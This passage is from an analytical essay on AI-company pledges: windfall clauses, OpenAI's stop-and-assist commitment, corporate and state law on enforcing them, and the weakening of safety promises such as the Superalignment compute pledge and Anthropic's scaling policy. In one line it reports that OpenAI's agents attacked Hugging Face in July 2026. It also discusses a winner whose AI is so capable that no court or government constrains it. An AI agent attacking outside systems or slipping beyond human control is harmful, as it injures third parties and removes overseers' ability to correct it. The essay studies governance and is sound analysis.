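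Goodwill, easier recruitment and lower political risk therefore matter legally as well as commercially, because they give directors a business reason to sign. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than companies with a poor one. A distant promise about profits seems unlikely to save an AI company nearly that much, but top researchers are so expensive that even a far smaller saving would be valuable. The benefits would also start when the company signed, years before any large payment.

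A corporate gift must be reasonable in size. Delaware courts treat the federal limit on tax deductions for such gifts, 10% of taxable income, as a helpful guide. A large windfall payment would exceed that limit, but this might not matter, because in *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, the courts approved a gift that one side valued at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%.

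O'Keefe and colleagues argue more convincingly that courts should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare the clause to stock options. In 2005, Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax, 53 times what the company had been worth earlier that year. The grant was probably still reasonable, because nobody knew in 2005 how valuable Facebook would become.

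This argument was strong in 2019, when signing had a low expected cost even for an optimistic company, but it is weaker for a frontier developer today. If OpenAI gave itself a 10% chance of earning $5 trillion a year a decade from now, signing would have an expected cost of about $170 billion, a fifth of the company's value. Its directors might find it difficult to defend such a gift while telling investors how close the company is to AGI.

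OpenAI and Anthropic probably have more freedom than Alphabet to sign such pledges, because both are public benefit corporations. China's company law requires firms to "bear social responsibilities." Chinese courts don't enforce this duty, but O'Keefe and colleagues see it as a promising sign that Chinese companies could make the pledges too.

### If shareholders try to stop the payments

A shareholder might wait until the company owed billions and then ask a court to block the payment. O'Keefe and colleagues expect such a challenge to fail, partly because it would come too late. In Delaware, shareholders generally have about three years from the day a company enters a contract to challenge it. In *Kahn v. Seaboard*, shareholders sued in 1990 over a 1986 contract, and the court rejected their argument that the company committed a new wrong each time it performed the contract.

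The same kind of time limit that defeated Musk's claims would therefore protect a windfall clause, which is another reason to sign early. If Alphabet had signed one in 2020, its shareholders would probably have lost their chance to object by now, but if it signed today, they could object until late 2029, when a windfall might be much closer.

The distributor's rights are a second obstacle for shareholders. Before a Delaware court blocks a contract, it considers the harm to others, and it almost never takes away the contractual rights of an innocent outsider. When the energy company El Paso agreed to merge with Kinder Morgan, the court found that shareholders would probably win their case against the deal, but it refused to change the terms because Kinder Morgan had not agreed to different ones.

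This protection depends on the distributor's independence. In a case about the cosmetics company Revlon, the court did block a friendly bidder's contractual rights, and it seems to have regarded the bidder as a participant in the wrongdoing. A court might be just as unsympathetic to a distributor controlled by the signatory's own managers. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would be a particularly poor distributor because Anthropic owns it and could tell it not to sue.

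The distributor's independence from the company also matters because the two can agree to change the contract. A company about to owe $247 billion could offer a compliant distributor $10 billion to cancel the debt. To prevent this, the contract could require consent from an outside trustee or the other signatories for any reduction in the amount owed.

### The certificate of incorporation

A company's certificate of incorporation is the founding document it files with the state. Lawyers often call it a charter, but the OpenAI Charter is something else, a page on OpenAI's website. Directors have no authority to act against the certificate, so a term in it restricts them much more than a published principle does.

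The certificate of OpenAI's for-profit company contains its mission and requires directors to consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. The certificate does not contain the stop-and-assist pledge, and Not For Private Gain concludes that OpenAI would have to add it to make the pledge legally binding on the company.

Even then, few people could enforce it. Shareholders are normally the ones who sue when directors violate a certificate. For suits over a PBC's duty to balance profit against its public benefit, Delaware also requires the shareholders who sue to own at least 2% of the company between them. At a listed company, $2 million in shares is enough if that is less. OpenAI isn't listed, and 2% of it is worth about $17 billion. Most investors with that much money in OpenAI would not want to make it help a competitor.

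A company usually needs the votes of both its directors and its shareholders to change its certificate of incorporation. At OpenAI, the Foundation must also approve any change to the mission. These rules help protect the mission, but they would make the stop-and-assist pledge difficult to add, because shareholders would have to vote for a term that could end their company's main business.

### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

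In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain interprets these agreements as requiring the new for-profit company to adopt the OpenAI Charter, and therefore to renew the stop-and-assist pledge.

Good evidence from Delaware supports that reading. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI committed to having the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. Not For Private Gain reports that an attorney in that office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got."

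California's wording is weaker. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees to "publish" the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission." On a narrow reading, this only requires OpenAI to keep the Charter online. Not For Private Gain applied roughly that test in its September 2026 review and rated OpenAI compliant because the Charter was still posted.

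The broader reading is that OpenAI also promised to act on the principles. This seems more natural, because the attorney general would have gained little from making OpenAI publish principles it was free to ignore. Even on this reading, a court could decide that a set of principles leaves directors to judge how and when to apply each one.

OpenAI may also be free to rewrite the Charter. The California memorandum separately lists changes that need the Foundation's written approval and changes that require 21 days' notice to the attorney general. Changes to the mission are on both lists, but changes to the Charter are on neither. OpenAI could argue that it only has to publish whichever version is current. The attorney general could answer that he agreed to the version that was online in October 2025. Delaware's attorney general is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate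 governance, which might or might not include deleting the pledge.

If OpenAI broke the California memorandum, the state's attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalties, so he would most likely ask the court to order OpenAI to comply. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. Delaware's attorney general could also act, because under state law she represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit, who are all of humanity. Members of the public are not parties to the California memorandum and probably can't enforce it.

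Either attorney general could also go beyond the agreements and argue that the nonprofit's directors had neglected their legal duty to the mission. But a suit to enforce stop-and-assist seems very unlikely. The attorney general would have to prove that a rival was safety-conscious and close to AGI, and then ask a judge to make one of the world's most valuable companies help it. OpenAI's first commitment in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California, where it says it generates over a billion dollars of economic benefit a year. California's attorney general, an elected official, would hesitate to put that at risk, although the risk to the state would be smaller if the rival were Anthropic, because the benefits would stay in San Francisco.

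The attorneys general are better placed to demand an explanation. Under the California memorandum, senior executives must be available to meet the attorney general's staff every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year. OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first report was due around the end of October 2026. It had not been published when Not For Private Gain completed its review in September, so there was no official account of how OpenAI would carry out the pledge.

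### Who inside OpenAI could order it to help a rival?

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the clearest power to make OpenAI stop something. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said nobody had resisted.

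The committee could probably bring about part of the "stop" in stop-and-assist. If it refused to let OpenAI release any new models, the company would gradually drop out of the market. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it isn't clear whether the committee could end a training run. OpenAI has never released the 2024 board document that sets out the committee's authority. Nothing public suggests that the committee could order OpenAI to give a rival its staff, chips or models.

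That decision would belong to the for-profit company's directors. If it counts as a safety and security issue, they may consider only the mission. Otherwise they must also weigh shareholders' interests, and would find it much harder to justify helping a competitor. OpenAI has not said publicly how it defines "safety and security." The pledge ought to qualify, since OpenAI says it made the pledge to leave time for safety precautions. The committee could strengthen the case by taking up the question itself, because the mission-only rule in the California memorandum explicitly covers the committee's decisions.

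The Foundation could replace directors who refused to honor the pledge. However, as of September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so those directors would have to dismiss themselves or each other. OpenAI had agreed to have a second independent Foundation director within a year of the restructuring, but the two directors it added in July joined both boards. Both directors also run companies that are major OpenAI customers.

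The Foundation seems poorly equipped to fight the company. Not For Private Gain found no evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation at the trial as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. According to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), the company did not respond when reporters asked for details of how OpenAI would protect the Foundation's independence.

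Shareholders could punish directors for honoring the pledge. With a two-thirds vote, they can remove up to a third of the company's board in any twelve months. The Foundation owns about 22.3% of the shares, too few to block such a vote alone. If votes follow shareholdings and the Foundation opposed the removal, holders of about 86% of the other shares would have to support it. That is a large majority, but a plan to hand data centers to Anthropic might well provoke that much opposition. The Foundation would then appoint the replacements, so shareholders could delay the plan more easily than they could defeat it.

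### What a stock-market listing would change

OpenAI is reportedly planning to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. A listing would not end the company's agreements with the attorneys general. The Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from a special class of shares and lasts as long as it keeps them. The company also needs the Foundation's approval to create most other kinds of shares that could vote for directors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that these powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing.

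Even if they survive, the Foundation's position would probably weaken as OpenAI sold new shares. If the Foundation's stake fell to 15%, only about 78% of the other owners would have to agree to remove a director.

If OpenAI listed its shares, far more people would also be able to sue. Shareholders with $2 million in stock, which a charity or a wealthy critic could easily afford, could sue its directors for neglecting the public benefit. Anthropic's shareholders already have this right because its shares began trading in November. But investors who think that directors care too little about profit can use the same rule.

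The most useful change might be in what OpenAI has to disclose. A company that sells shares to the public must warn investors about serious risks to its business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. A promise to stop competing under certain conditions is surely such a risk, so OpenAI would have a strong reason to explain in its prospectus whether it still intends to keep the pledge. Anthropic's listing had a similar effect on its founders' giving pledge, which the company described as revocable once it had to be precise. However, investors who won such a lawsuit would receive money for their losses and could not make OpenAI assist anyone.

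### California's SB 53

A statute binds companies whether or not they agree to it. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A safety promise in that framework is therefore enforceable, even though the company wrote it. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so the critics who accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety laws when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model can't take the company to court under SB 53 themselves. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about a ten-thousandth of one percent of OpenAI's value, so bad publicity would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

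OpenAI's response to the law illustrates a drawback of making promises enforceable. The company already had a safety policy called the Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and with the European Union's code of practice for AI. Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down" and lists several differences:

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
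|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a critical level of dangerous capability | OpenAI will stop developing it further | No such promise |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will work with third parties | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
| Models in use only inside OpenAI | Covered | Largely not covered |

OpenAI had not withdrawn the older framework, but it faces penalties under SB 53 only for breaking the newer one. A company that knows it will have to keep its promises has good reason to make fewer of them. A law requiring AI developers to honor whatever they had promised about sharing profits or helping rivals would probably also lead them to promise less.

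SB 53 doesn't require either kind of pledge. OpenAI could add stop-and-assist to its Frontier Governance Framework, which would give the attorney general a basis for fining it if a rival met the pledge's conditions and OpenAI kept competing with it. But a developer may change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI could therefore remove the pledge just as a rival was getting close to meeting those conditions.

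## Would the winner keep its word?

A company that can drop a pledge is most likely to do so just before keeping it would require a large sacrifice. With stop-and-assist, that happens during the race, when a rival pulls ahead, while with a windfall clause it happens after the race, when the winner has the money and no longer needs anything from the firms that trusted it.

### The winner's temptation

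In the late-clause example, the leader pledges 62.5% of the prize. Signing raises its payoff from 0.5 to 0.75, assuming it keeps the pledge. But once it has won safely, nobody can overtake it, and it would get 1 by keeping the whole prize.

A winner that refuses to pay gains the share it pledged multiplied by its donation enmity, here 0.625 × 0.4 = 0.25. Donation enmity is 0 for a winner that values the causes as highly as its own profits, which would gain nothing by refusing, and 1 for a winner that cares only about profits, which would gain 0.625.

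The closer the race, the more the winner gains by breaking its pledge. In the model, the smallest pledge that makes the leader fully safe is (1 − *s*)/(1 − *ds*), where *s* is the leader's safety without a clause and *d* is donation enmity. If the leader is already fairly safe (*s* = 0.8), a pledge of 29% is enough, and the winner would gain 0.12 by refusing to pay it. In a very close race (*s* = 0.2), the pledge has to be 87%, and the winner would gain 0.35 by refusing.

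Rivals can do this arithmetic too, and if they are sure the winner will keep everything, they race as they would without a clause, and the leader's payoff falls back to 0.5. Suppose instead that breaking the promise would reduce the winner's payoff by 0.1 through lawsuits, lost staff and public anger. Rivals could then rely on a pledge of at most 25%, because the winner would rather break a larger one. A 25% pledge raises the leader's safety only to 0.6 and its payoff to 0.54, so the leader would be better off facing a larger penalty for breaking its word.

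In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova and colleagues describe the clause as highly credible, but their result covers only firms that might leave during the race. A firm that leaves at that stage must compete without the clause, which may be worse than staying in. This doesn't deter a firm that has already won, because it has no rivals left. Bova and colleagues recognize that refusal to pay is the larger worry. They answer that firms have a lot to gain from a clause that works, and so have a powerful incentive to find a way to bind themselves. That is a good reason to look for a binding mechanism, but their model doesn't provide one.

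Some winners would probably pay anyway. O'Keefe and colleagues cite studies in which people gave more to charity if they had committed beforehand, partly because people dislike losing money they already think of as theirs. The studies concern individuals, but they are relevant because individuals make companies' decisions. Google also set an encouraging precedent. Before its 2004 stock-market listing, it said it would contribute about 1% of its equity and profits to a foundation, and it did so in 2005. However, Google had only a year to back out, and the share was a tenth of what a company earning 2% of GWP would owe under the 2020 brackets.

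### Refusing and waiting for the lawsuit

A distributor with a signed contract could sue, but the threat of a lawsuit might not be enough to make the company pay. Suppose the company owes $247 billion and has an 80% chance of losing in court, where the judge would order it to pay only what it already owed. Refusing would then cost it $198 billion on average, which is less than paying. For refusing to cost at least as much as paying, losing would have to cost the company at least another $62 billion. If its chance of losing were only 50%, that extra cost would have to be at least as large as the debt.

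The contract couldn't impose a fine of that size, because American courts generally refuse to enforce damages far above the real loss. It could charge interest, so that the company gained nothing by dragging out the case, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the company pay the distributor's legal fees. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from outside the contract, for example employees who might resign or a government that might seize the profits.

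The company might also pay its profits to shareholders before the distributor could collect. O'Keefe and colleagues answer that this would be illegal, since a company can pay dividends only out of what remains after its debts, and a binding windfall obligation is a debt. This rule wouldn't protect a pledge that isn't legally binding, because such a pledge creates no debt.

### A winner too powerful to sue

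All of this assumes courts still work. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that a company with large obligations under the clause would by definition be one of the most powerful organizations in the world. It might defeat any legal challenge, find loopholes nobody anticipated, or bribe and threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers.

Several partial remedies have been proposed. The contract could name courts that are stable and have wide international reach. The distributor could own part of the company and have a right to use any AI that would give the company an advantage in litigation. Paying the windfall would also make the company slightly less powerful.

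The right to use the company's AI is the most original of these ideas, but it depends on the cooperation of a company that has already decided to break its contract. It would work better if the distributor had access to each new model from the day the contract was signed, though the company could still withhold its best model.

O'Keefe and colleagues admit that whether the rule of law survives advanced AI depends on much more than their clause. One kind of winner would be extremely rich but still need courts to protect its property, governments to approve its data centers and customers to pay their bills. It could lose a great deal by openly defying a judge, so careful drafting could make a real difference. Another kind would have AI so capable that it no longer needed any of these. No contract would bind it, and unpaid donations would be a small part of the problem. The clause is therefore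 suited to a world in which the winner is rich but governments remain in charge.

### When the company that must stop is also the judge

A windfall clause at least has a trigger that accountants can check, whereas OpenAI's stop-and-assist pledge depends on OpenAI's own forecast about a rival.

Suppose reasonable estimates of the rival's chance of building AGI within two years range from 40% to 65%. The Charter's example trigger is 50%, so directors who don't want to stop can choose a forecast of 45%, and nobody can prove them wrong. They may even believe the forecast, since people who have spent years trying to win a race tend to think they still can.

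OpenAI also has the most to lose from keeping the pledge when the directors make this judgment. If AGI is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, and OpenAI has a 43% chance of winning when the rival meets the trigger, stopping then means an expected loss of 43. In 2018, if OpenAI had seen only a 10% chance of ever being in this position, the expected loss from the same pledge would have been about 4. It could gain goodwill immediately and leave the loss to later directors, who would have to answer to investors.

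The leader could break its word too. It might promise to slow down, share control or give board seats in return for help, then lose interest in keeping the promise once it had the other company's researchers and chips. A developer that expected this would be even less willing to step aside.

### Promises that gave way

In July 2023, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to a new team, Superalignment, that would work out how to control AI far smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, reported that the team never received close to that much. About six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. These sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Jan Leike, who had co-led the team,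 said publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by 2024 and still been on schedule. Because the promise was vague, nobody could clearly show that OpenAI had broken it, which is a good argument for O'Keefe and colleagues' requirement that outsiders can easily tell whether a company has paid.

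Anthropic's best-known promise lasted longer. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic committed to pause development if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- It was often unclear whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for example, but this didn't prove that they were dangerous. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and by the time they finished, more powerful models were available.
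- Governments had been slow to act on AI safety and had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

The underlying problem was competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead," Semafor reported. Anthropic argued that if it paused and less careful companies didn't, they would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

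Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed exceptions from the start. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Many people still understood the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

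Williams and Freund also describe a perverse incentive in Anthropic's old policy. Declaring that a model had reached a threshold would have forced the company to adopt expensive safeguards or pause, so it had a reason not to declare it. OpenAI would have the same reason not to declare that a rival had met the stop-and-assist trigger. Williams and Freund criticized the policy change at first, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. That is hard to dispute, though the same argument would excuse almost any broken promise.

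Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists the company's remaining promises in an appendix. They are conditional, and Anthropic decides whether the conditions hold. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay as long as necessary to show that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead. If every competitor close to such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay if it must.

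The first of these promises is nearly a stop-and-assist pledge in reverse, since the leader slows down instead of the follower. It is also fairly easy to keep, because in the race model a leader with a comfortable margin chooses full safety anyway. The appendix contains no firm promise for the most dangerous case, in which a careless rival is close behind, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing even in situations the appendix doesn't cover.

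### Scoring OpenAI's commitments

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated 20 commitments in OpenAI's restructuring agreements by comparing each with what was publicly known.

| Rating | Commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain | 1 |
| Too early to tell | 2 |

The reviewers found no definite breach, even though they are critics of the restructuring. But they could confirm full compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. "Presumed compliant" usually meant that they had seen no sign of a violation, and OpenAI keeps much of the relevant information private.

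The confirmed commitments mostly concern things that are easy to leave in place, such as the location of OpenAI's headquarters, the wording of its mission and the Charter on its website. The three doubtful ones require directors to put safety before profit, the company to give its nonprofit enough staff, and most directors to be independent. These three are much closer to what a stop-and-assist pledge would require. Two attorneys general also back them, while most of the industry's promises have no such backing.

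OpenAI's record on its Preparedness Framework is also mixed. It promised to review the document at least once a year, but in September 2026 the latest version was 17 months old. It also planned to add safeguards for models with critical capabilities before it built one. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI was still improvising those safeguards when it labeled its Astra model critical for cyberattacks.

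OpenAI removed its profit cap, and its 2026 principles don't include stop-and-assist. Both fit the same pattern, in which promises weaken as keeping them would mean giving up more. Lévesque attributes this partly to the cost of building AI, which forces companies to keep raising money from investors.

That explanation matters for the windfall clause because a company that had already won would need neither new investors nor protection from competitors. It could no longer say that keeping its word would let a less careful rival get ahead. The promises broken during the race are therefore stronger evidence against stop-and-assist, which a company would have to honor while still competing, than against the windfall clause. Still, a company that has grown used to revising its promises may well revise its promise to share profits.

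### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have also paused their own work for safety when nobody could force them to. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August, OpenAI paused some work on Astra as the model approached critical capability. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, then paused again in September.

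Anthropic's delay of its next model by at least six weeks is perhaps the best counterexample to the view that these companies never sacrifice anything. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to other work, including alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up almost half of a three-month lead.

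Yet a delay can be expensive for one company and still do little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that this delay would slow AI by only two or three days.

Anthropic's other new rule should have a larger effect. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making AI more capable. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei proposed for the industry would delay it by 126 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

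In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) more politely called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, but he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

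These pauses show that a company can act cautiously without a binding promise. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and still delayed its model nine months later. But in each case the company chose when to stop and for how long, and expected to keep competing afterward. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns. Stop-and-assist would require much more than any pause so far, because OpenAI would have to give up its chance of winning, and a rival's progress would determine when.

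### Making a pledge harder to break

Several devices could make either pledge more reliable, but each deals with only part of the problem.

| Device | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Transferring shares now | The winner refuses to hand over profits later | The company delays dividends or dilutes the stake |
| Independent trustees | The company and the recipient quietly cancel the debt | Trustees may lack the power to resist |
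| Small early payments | The company denies that it meant to be bound | The temptation grows with the sum |
| Binding only if all rivals sign | Signatories lose to firms that didn't sign | One refusal frees everyone, and the winner may still not pay |
| Outside judge of the trigger | The company judges its own case | The judge can't make it stop |
| Beneficiaries able and eager to sue | Nobody enforces the promise | A winner may be too powerful for the courts |
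| Government backing | The company is stronger than those it owes | The government may change its mind |

Transferring shares is the best safeguard against the winner breaking its promise, because the company gives something up before it knows whether it has won. A company that has only promised money can refuse to pay a distributor while paying everyone else. But if the distributor owns a tenth of the company's ordinary shares, the company can't lawfully withhold that tenth of the dividends without also withholding dividends from its founders and staff. O'Keefe and colleagues add that managers would owe the distributor the same legal duties as other shareholders. However, the cost of transferring shares is certain and immediate, so companies will offer less than they would promise from a distant windfall.

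Shares could also make a stop-and-assist pledge easier to keep. If OpenAI gave up a 43% chance of a prize worth 100 in exchange for a quarter of the leader's shares, and the leader then won, OpenAI would lose about 18 instead of 43. But paying in shares would add to the antitrust problem.

Trustees are useful only if the company needs their consent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports and must approve the reviewers. But under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*, the board only has to consult the Trust before changing the policy. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. A promise that the board can rewrite every few weeks is a weak constraint, even though some of the changes strengthened oversight, including the one that gave the Trust its powers over outside reviews.

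Small early payments create legal evidence and build a habit of paying, but a company that has paid $1 million a year without complaint may still object to paying $247 billion.

A pledge that binds only when every rival signs removes the excuse Anthropic gave in February, but it may never take effect. Anthropic's promise to match its competitors' safeguards has a similar weakness, because it applies only if all the relevant competitors have strong ones. If there were four, each with an independent 80% chance of qualifying, the chance that all four qualified would be only 41%. A pledge that depends on every rival signing also does nothing about a winner that refuses to pay, because by then the other companies' signatures no longer matter.

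An outside judge would help a stop-and-assist pledge more than any other device. OpenAI could appoint a panel of forecasters now, give it confidential access to both companies' results, and promise to accept its verdict. OpenAI could still ignore the panel, but it would have to do so in public. Anthropic's trouble with thresholds suggests that the evidence would often be unclear even to an honest panel, so the agreement would need a rule for doubtful cases. For example, the rule might require OpenAI to start negotiating with the rival when the panel's median forecast passes 50%, and to stop training larger models if the forecast is still above 50% three months later.

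Someone must also want to enforce the pledge. The $30 or so that a windfall trust might owe each person is too little for anyone to go to court over. A single distributor with its own lawyers would have a much stronger motive to sue. Under a stop-and-assist pledge, the rival has the most to gain from suing, but its evidence about its own progress and safety would be hard to trust, which is another reason to have an outside judge.

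Government backing is the only device in the table that might restrain a company richer than most countries. Anthropic itself says the best way to apply its industry recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers. But a government may be tempted to keep the money for its own citizens, or to go easy on a company it depends on for tax revenue and weapons. It might also lose a fight with the company. O'Keefe and colleagues find it hard to predict who would win if the public demanded a share of the windfall and the company resisted.

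A government would have much more leverage before the race ends, while the companies still want things from it. Congress could, for example, grant an antitrust exemption only to companies that have signed a windfall clause and accepted an outside judge for any promise to stop.
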